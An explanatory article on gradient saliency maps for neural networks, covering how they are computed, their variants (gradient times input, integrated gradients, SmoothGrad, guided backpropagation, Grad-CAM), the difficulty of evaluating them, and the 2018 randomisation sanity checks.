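# Gradient saliency maps as explanations of neural network predictions, and as a baseline for time series, text and graph models

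## What a saliency map claims to show

A saliency map gives every element of a model's input a score. Researchers use it to explain single predictions. If a neural network classifies a photograph as a greyhound, for example, the map should show which pixels led to that classification. Gradient saliency, one of the first such methods for neural networks, scores each element by how strongly a small change to it would change the network's output. It takes little compute and works on any differentiable model, so researchers routinely use it as a baseline for new explanation methods.

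### A network, its gradient and one prediction

A neural network is a function that turns one list of numbers into another through layers of simple arithmetic. Training adjusts the constants in this arithmetic, called weights, to fit a set of examples. A classifier outputs one score, called a logit, for each class it can recognise, and a final step, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. A typical image classifier maps about 150,000 pixel values to a thousand logits.

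The function is also differentiable, apart from isolated kinks, so a small change in one input number moves a logit roughly in proportion. The change in the logit divided by the change in the input is a slope, and the gradient is the list of these slopes, one per input number. If the slope is 2, raising the input by 0.01 raises the logit by about 0.02, and if the slope is zero, a tiny change does nothing. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes a gradient map as the relative effect of a tiny change in each pixel on one class score, and adds that it is debatable whether such tiny changes are the right measure of importance. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) equates the gradient map with adjoint sensitivity, which weather forecasters use to trace how a forecast quantity depends on the initial state of the atmosphere.

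A saliency map is computed after training, with the weights fixed. In *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) distinguish local explanations, which concern one prediction, from global ones, which concern the whole model. A saliency map is local, so a second photograph of the same greyhound gets its own map, and neither map describes the whole network.

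### Images, time series and graphs

An image is a grid of pixels, each usually with three colour values. Convolutional networks slide small filters across the grid, detecting edges in early layers and larger shapes in later ones.

A multivariate time series is a table of measurements over time, such as a patient's heart rate, blood pressure and temperature every hour for two days. Each entry is the value of one feature at one time step, so a saliency map can single out one feature at one moment. A recurrent network processes the steps in order and keeps a running summary of them. A temporal convolutional network slides filters along the time axis. A transformer computes a weighted mix of the other steps for every step, with weights that depend on the data. Text is also a sequence once software has turned each word or word piece into a vector of numbers.

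A graph consists of nodes and the edges between them, such as atoms and chemical bonds. A graph neural network (GNN) computes a representation of each node by repeatedly combining the representations of its neighbours. After three rounds, a node's representation depends on everything within three steps of it. In a saliency map for a graph, both nodes and edges can have scores.

### An older map with the same name

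In vision science, a saliency map shows which parts of a scene attract attention. Itti and Koch (2001), in *Computational Modelling of Visual Attention*, trace it to a 1985 model by Koch and Ullman. Their example is a red dinner jacket among black tuxedos, which draws attention whatever the onlooker's purpose. Veale, Hafed and Yoshida (2017), in *How is visual salience computed in the brain?*, explain that the map combines contrasts in colour, brightness, orientation and motion into one score per location, regardless of which contrast produced it. Researchers use the map to predict eye movements.

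The older kind of saliency map predicts where people look. It doesn't involve a classifier, and it is easy to check against eye-tracker recordings. No comparable instrument exists for checking the machine-learning map. That map can assign values near zero to a bright, conspicuous object if small changes to the object's pixels barely affect the class score.

### Sensitivity, contribution and need

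In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) phrase the user's question as "which features mattered, and by how much?" This question has at least three readings, which give different answers even in trivial cases.

Suppose a shop gives 10 percent off the bill, up to a maximum discount of $10. A customer buys a coat for $50 and socks for $10 and gets $6 off. The discount is equally *sensitive* to both prices, since adding a dollar to either one increases it by ten cents. The coat *contributes* $5 of the discount and the socks contribute $1. The *need* for each item is the amount of discount the customer would lose by returning it, which in this example equals its contribution, $5 for the coat and $1 for the socks.

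The next customer buys a coat for $120 and boots for $110, and the discount reaches its $10 cap. Changing either price by a dollar would not change the discount, so its sensitivity to both prices is zero, even though the two purchases produced the $10. Dividing the $10 between them requires a convention. An equal split gives each item $5, while a split by price gives the coat about $5.22 and the boots about $4.78. Neither item is necessary for the discount, because either one alone would earn the full $10.

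Gradient saliency measures sensitivity, so the second customer's map would be blank. In flat regions like this one, the gradient vanishes even though the input matters. This is called saturation, and it is common enough in neural networks to have prompted several alternatives to gradient saliency.

Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), in *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods*, give a mathematical case in which sensitivity and contribution rank the inputs in opposite orders. Their function is sin(X₁) + cos(X₂), which equals 1 at the point (0, 0). The slope there is 1 for X₁ and 0 for X₂, so X₁ is the important input by sensitivity. But the sine term equals 0 and the cosine term equals 1, so by contribution the whole output comes from X₂. Sensitivity is measured in units of output per unit of input (cents per dollar in the shop example), and contribution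 in units of output alone. Mamalakis and colleagues consider the two equally valuable, which seems right, but their figure for contribution depends on an implicit choice to credit X₂ with the whole cosine term. If contribution were instead measured as a change from the output at (0, 0), neither input would contribute anything, because (0, 0) is also the input being explained.

*Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) distinguishes necessary features, which change the prediction when altered, from sufficient ones, which make the rest of the input irrelevant. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) measures necessity by changing one feature's value many times and counting how often the output changes. It measures sufficiency by holding that value fixed, varying everything else, and counting how often the output stays the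 same. The necessary and sufficient features can be different parts of the same image. In an example from *Interpreting Interpretations* (2020), a dog's body is necessary for the class "English springer" while its head is sufficient. These tests make large changes to the input, and a gradient need not predict their effect because it describes only tiny ones.

Researchers use "saliency" and "attribution" inconsistently. Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, use "saliency" for contribution and call what the gradient measures "sensitivity", so by their definition a gradient saliency map does not show saliency. Mamalakis and colleagues reserve "attribution" for contribution, whereas Sarpong and Commey also count gradient methods as attribution. The wider sense, in which an attribution method assigns each input element either a share of the output or an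 influence on it, is more convenient. Christoph Molnar's textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* switches between the two meanings, first introducing a map whose pixels are "colored by their contribution", then explaining gradient methods by what would happen if a pixel changed.

All three questions are about the model. If a hospital's network responds strongly to blood pressure, lowering a patient's blood pressure would not necessarily improve the outcome. Sarpong and Commey say that confusing attribution with causal effect is a major source of misreading in high-stakes fields.

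A method should be judged on the question it addresses. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) argued that evaluation has to start by defining the goal, and *Null importance* (2026) argues much the same. Many experiments nevertheless score gradient saliency on contribution or need instead of on the question it addresses.

### Why nobody has the answer key

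Nobody can score explanations the way they score a classifier, by counting its mistakes on photographs that people have labelled. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, explain that people who understood the model well enough to recognise or write down a correct explanation would not need one. In an example from Molnar's chapter, a network correctly labelled a photograph of ramen as a soup bowl. One method highlighted ingredients such as the eggs, plus the area around the chopsticks, while another highlighted the egg and the upper part of the bowl. The network could have used either set of regions.

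*Faithfulness* is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model does, and *plausibility* is how convincing people find it. Someone who judges whether a saliency map looks sensible is judging its plausibility. *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2024) separates the two properties with extreme cases. A printout of all the model's weights would be perfectly faithful but would convince nobody. At the other extreme, people would find a record of the words they relied on perfectly plausible, even though it has nothing to do with the model. When a map looks strange, such as one that highlights the sofa behind a cat, the map may be wrong, or the network may really recognise cats by their sofas, which a developer would want to know.

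Even so, researchers have often judged explanations by whether they look plausible. Nauta and colleagues found that one in three of more than 300 papers introducing explanation methods supported them only with hand-picked examples that seem reasonable.

There are four main ways round the missing key, each with a hole in it.

Experimenters can test a saliency method by *randomising the model*, which means replacing the trained weights with random ones and computing the map again. If the map hardly changes, it cannot have depended much on what the network learned. Lyu and colleagues note that passing any check of this kind is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient.

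They can also *delete inputs* by blanking out the elements with the highest scores and measuring how far the class score falls. But a photograph full of grey holes resembles nothing in the training data. Bastings and Filippova point out that the score may fall because such an input, described as "off the data", is strange, and not because anything important is missing. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove that two standard deletion tests can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. Comprehensiveness measures how much the score drops when the highlighted part is removed, and sufficiency measures how much of the score remains when only the highlighted part is kept. In the shop example, for the customer with the $120 coat and the $110 boots, an explanation that highlights only the coat does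 perfectly on sufficiency and gets zero for comprehensiveness.

A third approach is to build a dataset in which the experimenter decides what determines the label. Mamalakis and colleagues generated images of 65 by 65 pixels containing circular and square frames and trained a convolutional network on 450,000 of them to decide which shape covered more area. Every pixel in a circle should then count towards "circles" and every pixel in a square against it. This holds only if the network has learned the intended rule, which its accuracy of just above 99 percent makes likely but doesn't prove. These expected values also assume a blank image as the point of comparison, so they describe what each pixel contributes to the prediction. A gradient map shows how sensitive the prediction is to each pixel, so it can score poorly against them even when it shows that sensitivity correctly.

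Finally, experimenters can ask people whether a map looks right, which measures plausibility. A better design has people use the explanation to predict what the model will do. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021), crowd workers guessed how a text classifier would label reviews, then edited the reviews to lower its confidence. None of the explanations improved their guesses, although some that described the model as a whole helped with the editing. It is hard to tell from a null result like this whether the explanations were unfaithful, or faithful but hard to use.

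### Two meanings of "baseline", and a control

The word "baseline" causes trouble in this literature because it has two unrelated meanings, sometimes in the same paper.

One meaning of "baseline" is a neutral input from which a method measures change, as in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017). "Reference input" is the clearer name. Sarpong and Commey list the common choices: all zeros, the average of the data, a sample from the training set, or a blurred copy of the image. The choice affects the scores. If the reference input is an all-black image, a black pixel has not changed, so a method that multiplies by the change gives it a score of zero even if the object in the picture is black.

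"Baseline" also has the ordinary scientific meaning of a simple method that a new method ought to beat, or a "comparison baseline". Gradient saliency needs no reference input because it uses only the slope at the input itself, but it is among the most common comparison baselines.

If gradient saliency does no better than chance on a test, a new method can outscore it and still be poor. The comparison therefore needs a random control, which assigns scores at random and goes through the same test. If the planted evidence fills a tenth of each input, about a tenth of the control's top picks will fall on it, so a method that places 12 percent of its top picks there has found very little. In a deletion test, blanking out pixels at random also lowers the class score, so only the drop beyond that counts in a map's favour.

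Researchers have also used random explanations to test measures of faithfulness, ruling out as weak those that don't distinguish serious explanations from random ones. Lyu and colleagues consider this circular, because the comparison also requires explanations already known to be fairly faithful, and anyone who had those would have little need for the measure.

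## How the gradient map is computed, and why it became the default

Engineers and statisticians had long used derivatives to see how a model reacts to its inputs. Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues used them to explain single predictions in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (2009). For a two-class classifier, their explanation is the gradient of the probability of the positive class. A positive entry means that increasing the corresponding feature a little would raise the probability, and the size of the entry gives the strength of the effect.

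Their most realistic test came from drug discovery. They trained a Gaussian process classifier, a statistical model that outputs smooth probabilities, on 2,000 chemical compounds to predict which ones cause mutations in DNA. The input for each compound was its counts of 142 molecular substructures. They then computed gradients for 4,512 other compounds and ranked the substructures by their average gradient. Nine of the ten substructures that chemists already knew to be toxic came near the top, with a mean rank of 19, and the five known to neutralise toxicity had a mean rank of 138. The gradients for individual compounds also matched a known exception. Epoxides make most compounds mutagenic, but not steroids, and the epoxide gradient was just below zero for nearly all steroids containing one.

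This is decent evidence, though it simultaneously tests whether the classifier had learned real chemistry and whether the gradient described the classifier. It also helped that each input was a count of something chemists have a name for, unlike a single pixel, which means nothing by itself.

### From a linear score to a map of pixels

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied the idea to a convolutional network that they had trained on 1.2 million photographs in a thousand classes. Their derivation starts from a model simple enough that nobody would need a map. Suppose the score for class c is a weighted sum of the pixel values:

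S_c(I) = w · I + b

I is the image written as a list of numbers, w holds one weight for each number, and b is a constant. The size of a weight then gives the importance of its pixel for the class, and that importance is the same for every image.

A deep network is not linear, but close to a particular image I₀ a linear function approximates it. This is the first-order Taylor expansion:

S_c(I) ≈ S_c(I₀) + w · (I − I₀), where w = ∂S_c/∂I at I₀

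The gradient w serves as the weights, but each image has its own gradient. Many networks consist of weighted sums and ReLUs, units that pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. For such a network, the approximation is exact until a change to the image switches some ReLU on or off. In a large network, a very small change can do this.

Backpropagation finds all the slopes in w together, which is faster than nudging each of the 150,000 pixel values in turn and rerunning the network each time. The software first runs the network forward and stores the values in every layer. Then it works back from the logit to the input, multiplying by the slope of each operation it passes and adding up the results wherever one value fed into several later ones. The slope of a weighted sum with respect to one of its inputs is that input's weight. The slope of a ReLU is 1 if its input was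 positive and 0 if it was negative.

A small network with two inputs shows how the calculation works. Its hidden units are h₁ = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − 3x₁), and its score is S = 4h₁ + 5h₂. At x₁ = x₂ = 1, the first unit outputs 1, the second receives −2 and outputs 0, and the score is 4. The derivative of S is 4 with respect to h₁ and 5 with respect to h₂, but the ReLU in h₂ has zero slope for negative inputs, so only h₁ contributes to the gradient. The gradient is therefore 4 × 2 = 8 for x₁ and 4 × (−1) = −4 for x₂. Raising x₁ by 0.01 raises the score by 0.08, to 4.08, which matches the gradient of 8.

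Training uses backpropagation to compute gradients with respect to the weights. To make a saliency map, the software keeps the weights fixed and uses the same procedure to compute gradients with respect to the input.

In a colour image, each pixel has three slopes, one for each colour channel, and any of them can be negative. Simonyan and colleagues took the absolute values and kept the largest:

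M_ij = max over channels k of |w_ijk|

The map uses the absolute value because a large slope of either sign marks a pixel where a small change moves the score a lot. They expected such pixels to lie on the object, which is plausible but doesn't follow from the derivation. The maps shown in the paper, the first published examples, were each averaged over ten cropped and mirrored versions of a photograph rather than taken directly from one backward pass.

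### The logit or the probability

Baehrens and colleagues differentiated a probability, whereas Simonyan and colleagues differentiated the logit. Simonyan and colleagues explained their choice where they described generating artificial images to maximise a class score. The probability of "goose" can rise because the goose logit rises or because the logits for other classes fall, and they wanted only increases in the goose logit. They also tried maximising the probability, but the resulting images were less striking.

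The same consideration applies to saliency maps. If P_k is the softmax probability of class k, then

∂P_c/∂x = P_c × (∂S_c/∂x − Σ_k P_k ∂S_k/∂x)

so the gradient of one probability contains the gradients of all the logits. With two classes, the formula reduces to P_c(1 − P_c) times the difference between the two logit gradients. At a probability of 0.999 the factor in front is about 0.001, and the whole map nearly vanishes because the network is confident. The ranking of the pixels survives this shrinkage, but the strengths of two maps are no longer comparable.

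The logit map can also mislead, by highlighting pixels that don't affect the predicted probabilities, which depend only on the differences between logits. If brightening a pixel raises all thousand logits by the same amount, the pixel gets a high score even though no probability changes. To explain why the network chose greyhound over whippet, it is better to use the gradient of the difference between those two logits.

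### The localisation test of 2013

The only numerical test of the maps in the 2013 paper was the localisation task of ILSVRC-2013, that year's ImageNet image recognition challenge. Entrants had five guesses to name the object in a photograph and draw a box around it.

Simonyan and colleagues used their saliency maps to draw a box around the object in an image. They sampled the object's colours from the pixels in the top 5 percent of saliency and the background's colours from the pixels in the bottom 30 percent. GraphCut, a segmentation algorithm, then used these colours to divide the image into object and background. They drew the box around the largest connected piece of the object.

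The resulting error was 46.4 percent. The winner, a fully supervised system trained on boxes drawn by people, had an error of 29.9 percent. The group's entry from the year before, an older kind of system that was also fully supervised, had an error of 50.0 percent on the same dataset.

The 2013 network was trained on class labels without any boxes, so its gradient clearly carries some information about where the object is. The error rate may slightly understate how well the map locates objects, because a well-placed box with the wrong label still counts as an error, and the network's five best guesses missed the correct class on 17.7 percent of the validation images. However, GraphCut drew the outline. The team had added it because they suspected that the map might cover only the most distinctive part of an object. They also reported no control, such as always guessing a large box in the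 middle of the photograph, where people tend to place their subject.

The task is a weak test of explanation whether a map scores well or badly, because it rewards highlighting the object. If a network recognises boats by the water around them, a faithful map highlights the water and fails. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* raises this objection to bounding boxes in general and gives the example of a cabbage butterfly, where some of the attribution falls on the leaf. A map can also highlight the object but misidentify which part of it the network used.

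### Gradient times input

A simple function such as S = 3a − 2b makes it easier to see what the gradient measures. At a = 0.1 and b = 5, the score is 0.3 − 10 = −9.7.

| | a | b | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 0.1 | 5 | |
| Gradient | 3 | −2 | a |
| Gradient times input | 0.3 | −10 | b |

The gradient ranks a first because a small increase in a changes the score more than the same increase in b. But almost all of the score comes from b. Gradient times input, xᵢ × ∂S/∂xᵢ, measures how much each input contributes to the score. For a linear function, it equals the amount the score would drop if that input were set to zero.

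Neither ranking is wrong, but the gradient's ranking depends on the units. Suppose b is a length in centimetres and someone records it in decimetres. Its value becomes 0.5, its slope becomes −20, and the gradient now ranks b first, although the case is the same. This rarely matters for images, because all pixels share one scale. For a table of heart rates, blood pressures and temperatures, the ranking depends on how the analyst scaled each column. Gradient times input doesn't change with the scale, but it does change when the zero point moves. A temperature of 0 °C gets a score of zero, while the same temperature recorded as 32 °F gets a nonzero score.

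According to *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, researchers first proposed multiplying the gradient by the input simply to make maps sharper. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, point out that some of this sharpness may come from the image itself. A black-and-white edge in the image can appear in the product even if the gradient has no such edge.

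### Saturation and integrated gradients

The multiplication does not help where the gradient is zero. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* illustrates this with the function

f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x)

The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays there. At x = 2, the gradient is 0, so gradient times input is 2 × 0 = 0, even though setting x to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0. The same thing happened with the customer whose discount had reached its cap.

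Baehrens and colleagues had already encountered a milder form of the problem. The class probability can peak at the centre of a cluster of data, and the gradient there is zero. They suggested using second derivatives at such points, which still show the direction that matters most but not which way to move along it. They acknowledged that this fails where the function is completely flat, because the second derivatives are zero too.

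Integrated gradients solves the problem by looking beyond the input. It moves in a straight line from a reference input x′ to the actual input x, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies by the distance:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

For the function above with a reference input of 0, the slope is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The average slope is ½, and multiplying it by the change in input, 2, gives 1, the full output. Software approximates the integral by averaging the slope at several points along the path. Four evenly spaced points, at 0.25, 0.75, 1.25 and 1.75, give the exact answer here. For real networks, *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* gives the number of gradient computations needed as 20 to 300.

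The scores always add up to S(x) − S(x′), a property known as completeness. In the shop, integrated gradients with an empty basket as the reference input splits the $10 discount by price, giving $5.22 to the coat and $4.78 to the boots. The Shapley value, an older method from economics, would give them $5 each, because it adds the items one at a time in every possible order and averages what each contributes when added. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* compares the two methods on another small function and calls the choice between them somewhat subjective.

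The result also depends on the reference input. If it is 1.5 instead of 0 in the earlier example, the function is flat along the whole path and the score is 0 again. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* therefore recommends checking that the output at the reference input is close to zero. This check is sensible, but many possible reference inputs pass it.

### Noisy maps and SmoothGrad

Gradient maps of real photographs are visibly noisy, with bright pixels scattered over both the object and the background. Smilkov and colleagues suspected that this happens because the gradient fluctuates with tiny changes in the input. They added imperceptible random noise to an image and tracked the gradient for one pixel along the straight line between the original and the noisy version. The network classified every image on that line correctly, but the gradients for the pixel's red, green and blue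 values varied widely.

SmoothGrad averages these swings out. If M(x) is the gradient map of the input x, then

SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) × Σ M(x + noise)

with fresh Gaussian noise for each of the n copies. Smilkov and colleagues recommend noise with a standard deviation of 10 to 20 percent of the range of pixel values, and they saw little change beyond 50 copies. *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks in Image Classification* (2021) describes SmoothGrad as an extension rather than a standalone method, since the same averaging works for other gradient-based maps.

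The evidence for smoothing was visual. Smilkov and colleagues looked through 200 images and found the smoothed maps more coherent than those from the plain gradient or integrated gradients. They acknowledged that the scattered pixels might accurately reflect how the network decides, in which case smoothing would remove accurate information.

SmoothGrad does little about saturation. In the example with f(x), if inputs range from 0 to 2, 20 percent noise has a standard deviation of 0.4. This noise moves an input of 2 below 1, where the slope is not zero, in only about 0.6 percent of copies. The average gradient over 50 copies will therefore usually still be exactly zero.

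### Changing the backward pass

Guided backpropagation attacks the clutter by altering the rule at the ReLUs. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, developed it from DeconvNet, an earlier method for showing which patterns in an image activate a given unit. Simonyan and colleagues had shown that DeconvNet is equivalent to the plain gradient everywhere except at the ReLUs. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) sets out the differences there, which four made-up units are enough to illustrate:

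| Input to the ReLU | Slope arriving from the layer above | Plain gradient passes on | DeconvNet passes on | Guided backpropagation passes on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 1.1 | 0 | 1.1 | 0 |
| −4 | −0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The plain gradient passes nothing back through inactive units, DeconvNet passes back no negative slopes, and guided backpropagation applies both rules, so its signal reaches the image only along paths with positive slopes through active units. Nielsen, Dera and colleagues (2021) say in *Robust Explainability* that this may reduce noise in some cases.

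A guided backpropagation map is not the derivative of the class score, so it doesn't predict what a small change to a pixel would do. Smilkov and colleagues found that guided backpropagation gave the sharpest maps of the methods they compared but was prone to fail on plain backgrounds. It also seemed the worst at separating two objects in one photograph, and in 2018 it failed a test with randomised networks.

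Grad-CAM avoids pixel-level clutter by never going back as far as the pixels. It stops at the last convolutional layer, which consists of a stack of small grids called feature maps. Each grid Aᵏ records how strongly one learned pattern is present at each location. The formula has two steps:

αₖ = average over all locations of ∂S_c/∂Aᵏ

Grad-CAM = ReLU(Σₖ αₖ Aᵏ)

If one pattern has an average slope of 0.5 and a value of 4 at some location, and another has a slope of −0.2 and a value of 5, the location scores 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 × 5 = 1. This is close to gradient times input, but uses learned patterns instead of pixels. A ReLU then discards locations that count against the class, and the software enlarges the grid to the size of the photograph. In VGG-16, a common image network, each cell of the 14 by 14 grid covers 16 by 16 pixels. *Saliency Maps* describes a combined version, Guided Grad-CAM, that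 multiplies the coarse map by a pixel-level one to recover the detail.

### Why the plain gradient became the comparison baseline

Each of these variants began as a modification of the plain gradient, so it was the natural baseline. Smilkov and colleagues called it the "vanilla" method, a name still in use. Later papers with quite different methods kept the comparison, mainly because it takes almost no work.

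The plain gradient takes one backward pass, which is about as long as running the network once or twice more. SmoothGrad at its usual setting needs 50 backward passes. The plain gradient also has no noise level or number of steps to tune, so researchers who use it as a baseline can't be accused of tuning it badly. It needs no reference input, so they don't have to decide, for example, what counts as a "neutral" blood pressure. It works on convolutional networks, recurrent networks, transformers and GNNs, whereas Grad-CAM in its usual form requires convolutional layers and guided backpropagation requires ReLUs.

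Gradients also have a more theoretical advantage. Two networks that compute the same function have identical gradients, even if their internal wiring differs. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* calls this property implementation invariance and shows that DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, which pass scores backward by their own rules, lack it.

Finally, software libraries already implement the method. Captum, a library for the PyTorch framework, provides it under the name "Saliency", and *Saliency Maps* lists tf-keras-vis, iNNvestigate and DeepExplain as other toolboxes for such maps. The only real requirement is access to the model's internals. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* that, for many of the strongest models that handle both images and text, outsiders can submit inputs and read outputs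 but cannot compute gradients.

None of these reasons concerns accuracy. They make the gradient a convenient opponent, which is not the same as a strong one.

In a recent example, Gu and colleagues developed a method that searches for the set of image regions that best preserves a prediction. They scored it by insertion, which means they started from a blanked-out image, revealed the regions from most to least important, and averaged the network's response along the way. On photographs that a ResNet-101 network had classified correctly, the plain gradient scored 0.4658 and their best variant scored 0.8478.

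The gap is large, but the comparison favoured the search. It picks regions by the network's response to partly revealed images, which is almost exactly what insertion measures, and it ran the network about 3,700 times per photograph. The results for this network also include no random ordering of the regions, so we can't tell how much of the 0.4658 is better than chance. More elaborate methods don't always score higher than the plain gradient. On an image network from the CLIP family, which learns from pictures with captions, the plain gradient scored 0.3392, while IGOS++, which optimises a mask for each image, scored 0.2592.

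Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, use the gradient both as one of the six explanation methods they compare and as a training signal. In some of their experiments, they penalise the network during training whenever its gradient falls outside the object it is supposed to recognise. This penalty requires a new map for every training image at every step, so a method that needs little computation is attractive. They chose the plain gradient because an earlier study had found that it worked best among several candidates, although the differences were modest.

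### One name, several calculations

A method with no settings still leaves choices, and papers make them differently under the same name. The most common one is how to combine the colour channels. Consider three pixels with these slopes:

| Pixel | Red | Green | Blue | Largest absolute value | Sum of absolute values | Signed sum | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0 | 0 | **6** | 6 | 6 | 36 |
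| B | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 | **9** | 27 |
| C | 5 | −5 | 0 | 5 | **10** | 0 | **50** |

Simonyan and colleagues took the largest absolute value, so their map would rank pixel A first. Dembinsky and colleagues summed the absolute values in their training penalty, which ranks C first. The signed sum, which measures the effect of making a pixel brighter without changing its tint, ranks B first and is zero for C.

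*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* left saliency maps out of its comparison because taking the absolute value hides the difference between evidence for a class and evidence against it. Smilkov and colleagues found that whether to keep the sign depends on the data. In a set of handwritten digits that are always white on black, a positive slope means that ink at that spot supports the class. In photographs, a dark ball on a bright background produces negative slopes and a white ball on a dark background positive ones, and the absolute value gave clearer pictures. With SmoothGrad, it also matters whether the software averages the slopes before or after taking absolute values. Slopes of 1 and −1 from two noisy copies average to 0, but their absolute values average to 1, so the noise stays in.

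Papers also differ in which output they differentiate. Nielsen and colleagues use "gradient" for the derivative of either the logit or the probability. *Saliency Maps* once refers to the gradient of the loss function, the quantity that training minimises, although its formula uses the class score. Dembinsky and colleagues differentiate the logit of the correct class during training and the logit of the predicted class during evaluation, so the two maps differ whenever the network's prediction is wrong.

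How the map is displayed can also change a reader's impression. A few pixels usually have far larger slopes than the rest, and Smilkov and colleagues advise capping the values at the 99th percentile because the picture may otherwise come out almost entirely black.

In text, each word piece enters the network as a vector of hundreds of numbers, so the rule for combining their slopes into one score affects the map much more than it does for a pixel's three colour values. A common choice is the square root of the sum of the squared slopes. In a multivariate time series, each feature at each time step is a single number with its own slope, so slopes are combined only to get one score for the whole time step.

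## The 2018 tests with randomised networks

Smilkov and colleagues judged SmoothGrad by visual inspection, which was common practice at the time. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) showed that visual inspection can establish little. They compared the output of several saliency methods with that of an edge detector, an image filter that marks sharp changes in brightness and uses neither the network nor its training data. The edge detector's output looked strikingly like some of the saliency maps and even highlighted parts of the object that seem relevant to the class.

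The team therefore proposed two tests that an edge detector is bound to fail. The first randomises the network's learned weights, and the second shuffles the labels of the training images before training.

### Resetting the weights

The *model parameter randomisation test* compares the maps before and after resetting weights. Adebayo and colleagues ran it in two versions. In the cascading version, they reset the layer nearest the output, computed the map, then reset the next layer down as well, and continued until they had reset every layer. In the independent version, they reset a single layer and left the others as trained, which shows how much the map depends on that layer.

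The tests on photographs used Inception v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, whose weights were reset in 17 steps. Other tests used a small convolutional network and a multi-layer perceptron (a stack of fully connected layers), both trained to classify handwritten digits from MNIST and small pictures of clothing from Fashion MNIST. The new weights were drawn from a truncated normal distribution, and a uniform distribution gave the same results.

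The team compared the maps with four measures:

- Spearman rank correlation with signs, which ranks the pixels by score in each map and correlates the ranks.
- Spearman rank correlation on absolute values, which ignores whether a score is positive or negative.
- The structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares average level, contrast and pattern patch by patch.
- The correlation between histograms of oriented gradients (HOG), which summarise the directions of the edges in each part of a picture.

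They used SSIM and HOG only on the ImageNet photographs, because both measures suit natural images. To find out how unrelated maps score, they compared the gradient maps of 50 photographs with random noise. All four averages were within 0.002 of zero.

### Shuffling the labels

For the *data randomisation test*, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels of MNIST and Fashion MNIST, so that a picture of a 3 might carry the label 7. They trained each network until it got more than 95 percent of the shuffled training set right. Since the labels no longer follow any pattern, the network can only memorise them, and it does no better than guessing on new images. The team computed maps for the same test images from this network and from one trained on the true labels. As an example of their reasoning, they say that if someone assigned diagnoses to CT scans at random and the explanation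 didn't change, it never explained how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

### Which maps changed

The plain gradient map changed substantially in both tests, and SmoothGrad changed substantially when the labels were shuffled. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that Grad-CAM also passed, although its result was less clear because its SSIM scores on Inception v3 stayed among the highest, close to those of the methods that failed.

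The maps from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM did not change on any architecture or dataset, however many layers the team reset. For a network trained to estimate children's ages from bone X-rays, the guided backpropagation map was virtually indistinguishable from the one produced with completely random weights, so a radiologist could not have told from it whether the network had learned anything. Shuffling the labels did alter the guided backpropagation maps, but most of the digit still had positive scores, and a viewer might well accept such a map as an explanation.

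For integrated gradients and gradient times input, the result depended on the similarity measure. In the maps of a junco, a small bird, the bird's outline remained visible after the team had randomised several blocks of Inception v3. SSIM, HOG and the rank correlation of absolute values also showed that the maps stayed similar to the originals. But the rank correlation of signed values fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. The maps still showed where the bird was, but their signs had become arbitrary and no longer separated evidence for the class from evidence against it.

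### Why the outline survives

Both methods multiply the input by a quantity computed from the network. With a black reference input, the background of an MNIST digit therefore scores 0 for any network. On a white stroke, where the input is 1, gradient times input equals the gradient. If the gradients are random, the map still shows the digit, but with random signs.

Adebayo and colleagues checked this without a network. They multiplied one image by two unrelated sets of random numbers, used in place of gradients, and compared the two products. The image's structure dominated both products, especially when the image contained many zeros.

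"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" also works through the linear model f(x) = w · x. Its gradient is w, so new random weights turn the gradient map into white noise. Integrated gradients instead returns a noisy version of the input image. The paper gives this result as (x − x′) ⊙ w/2, where ⊙ means multiplication element by element, but the division by 2 is an error caused by an extra α in the integral. The gradient is w at every point of the path, so its average is w and the standard definition gives (x − x′) ⊙ w. With one input, w = 2, x = 3 and x′ = 0, the score should be 6, the full change in the output, but the printed formula gives 3. The error does not affect the argument, because halving every score does not change the ranking.

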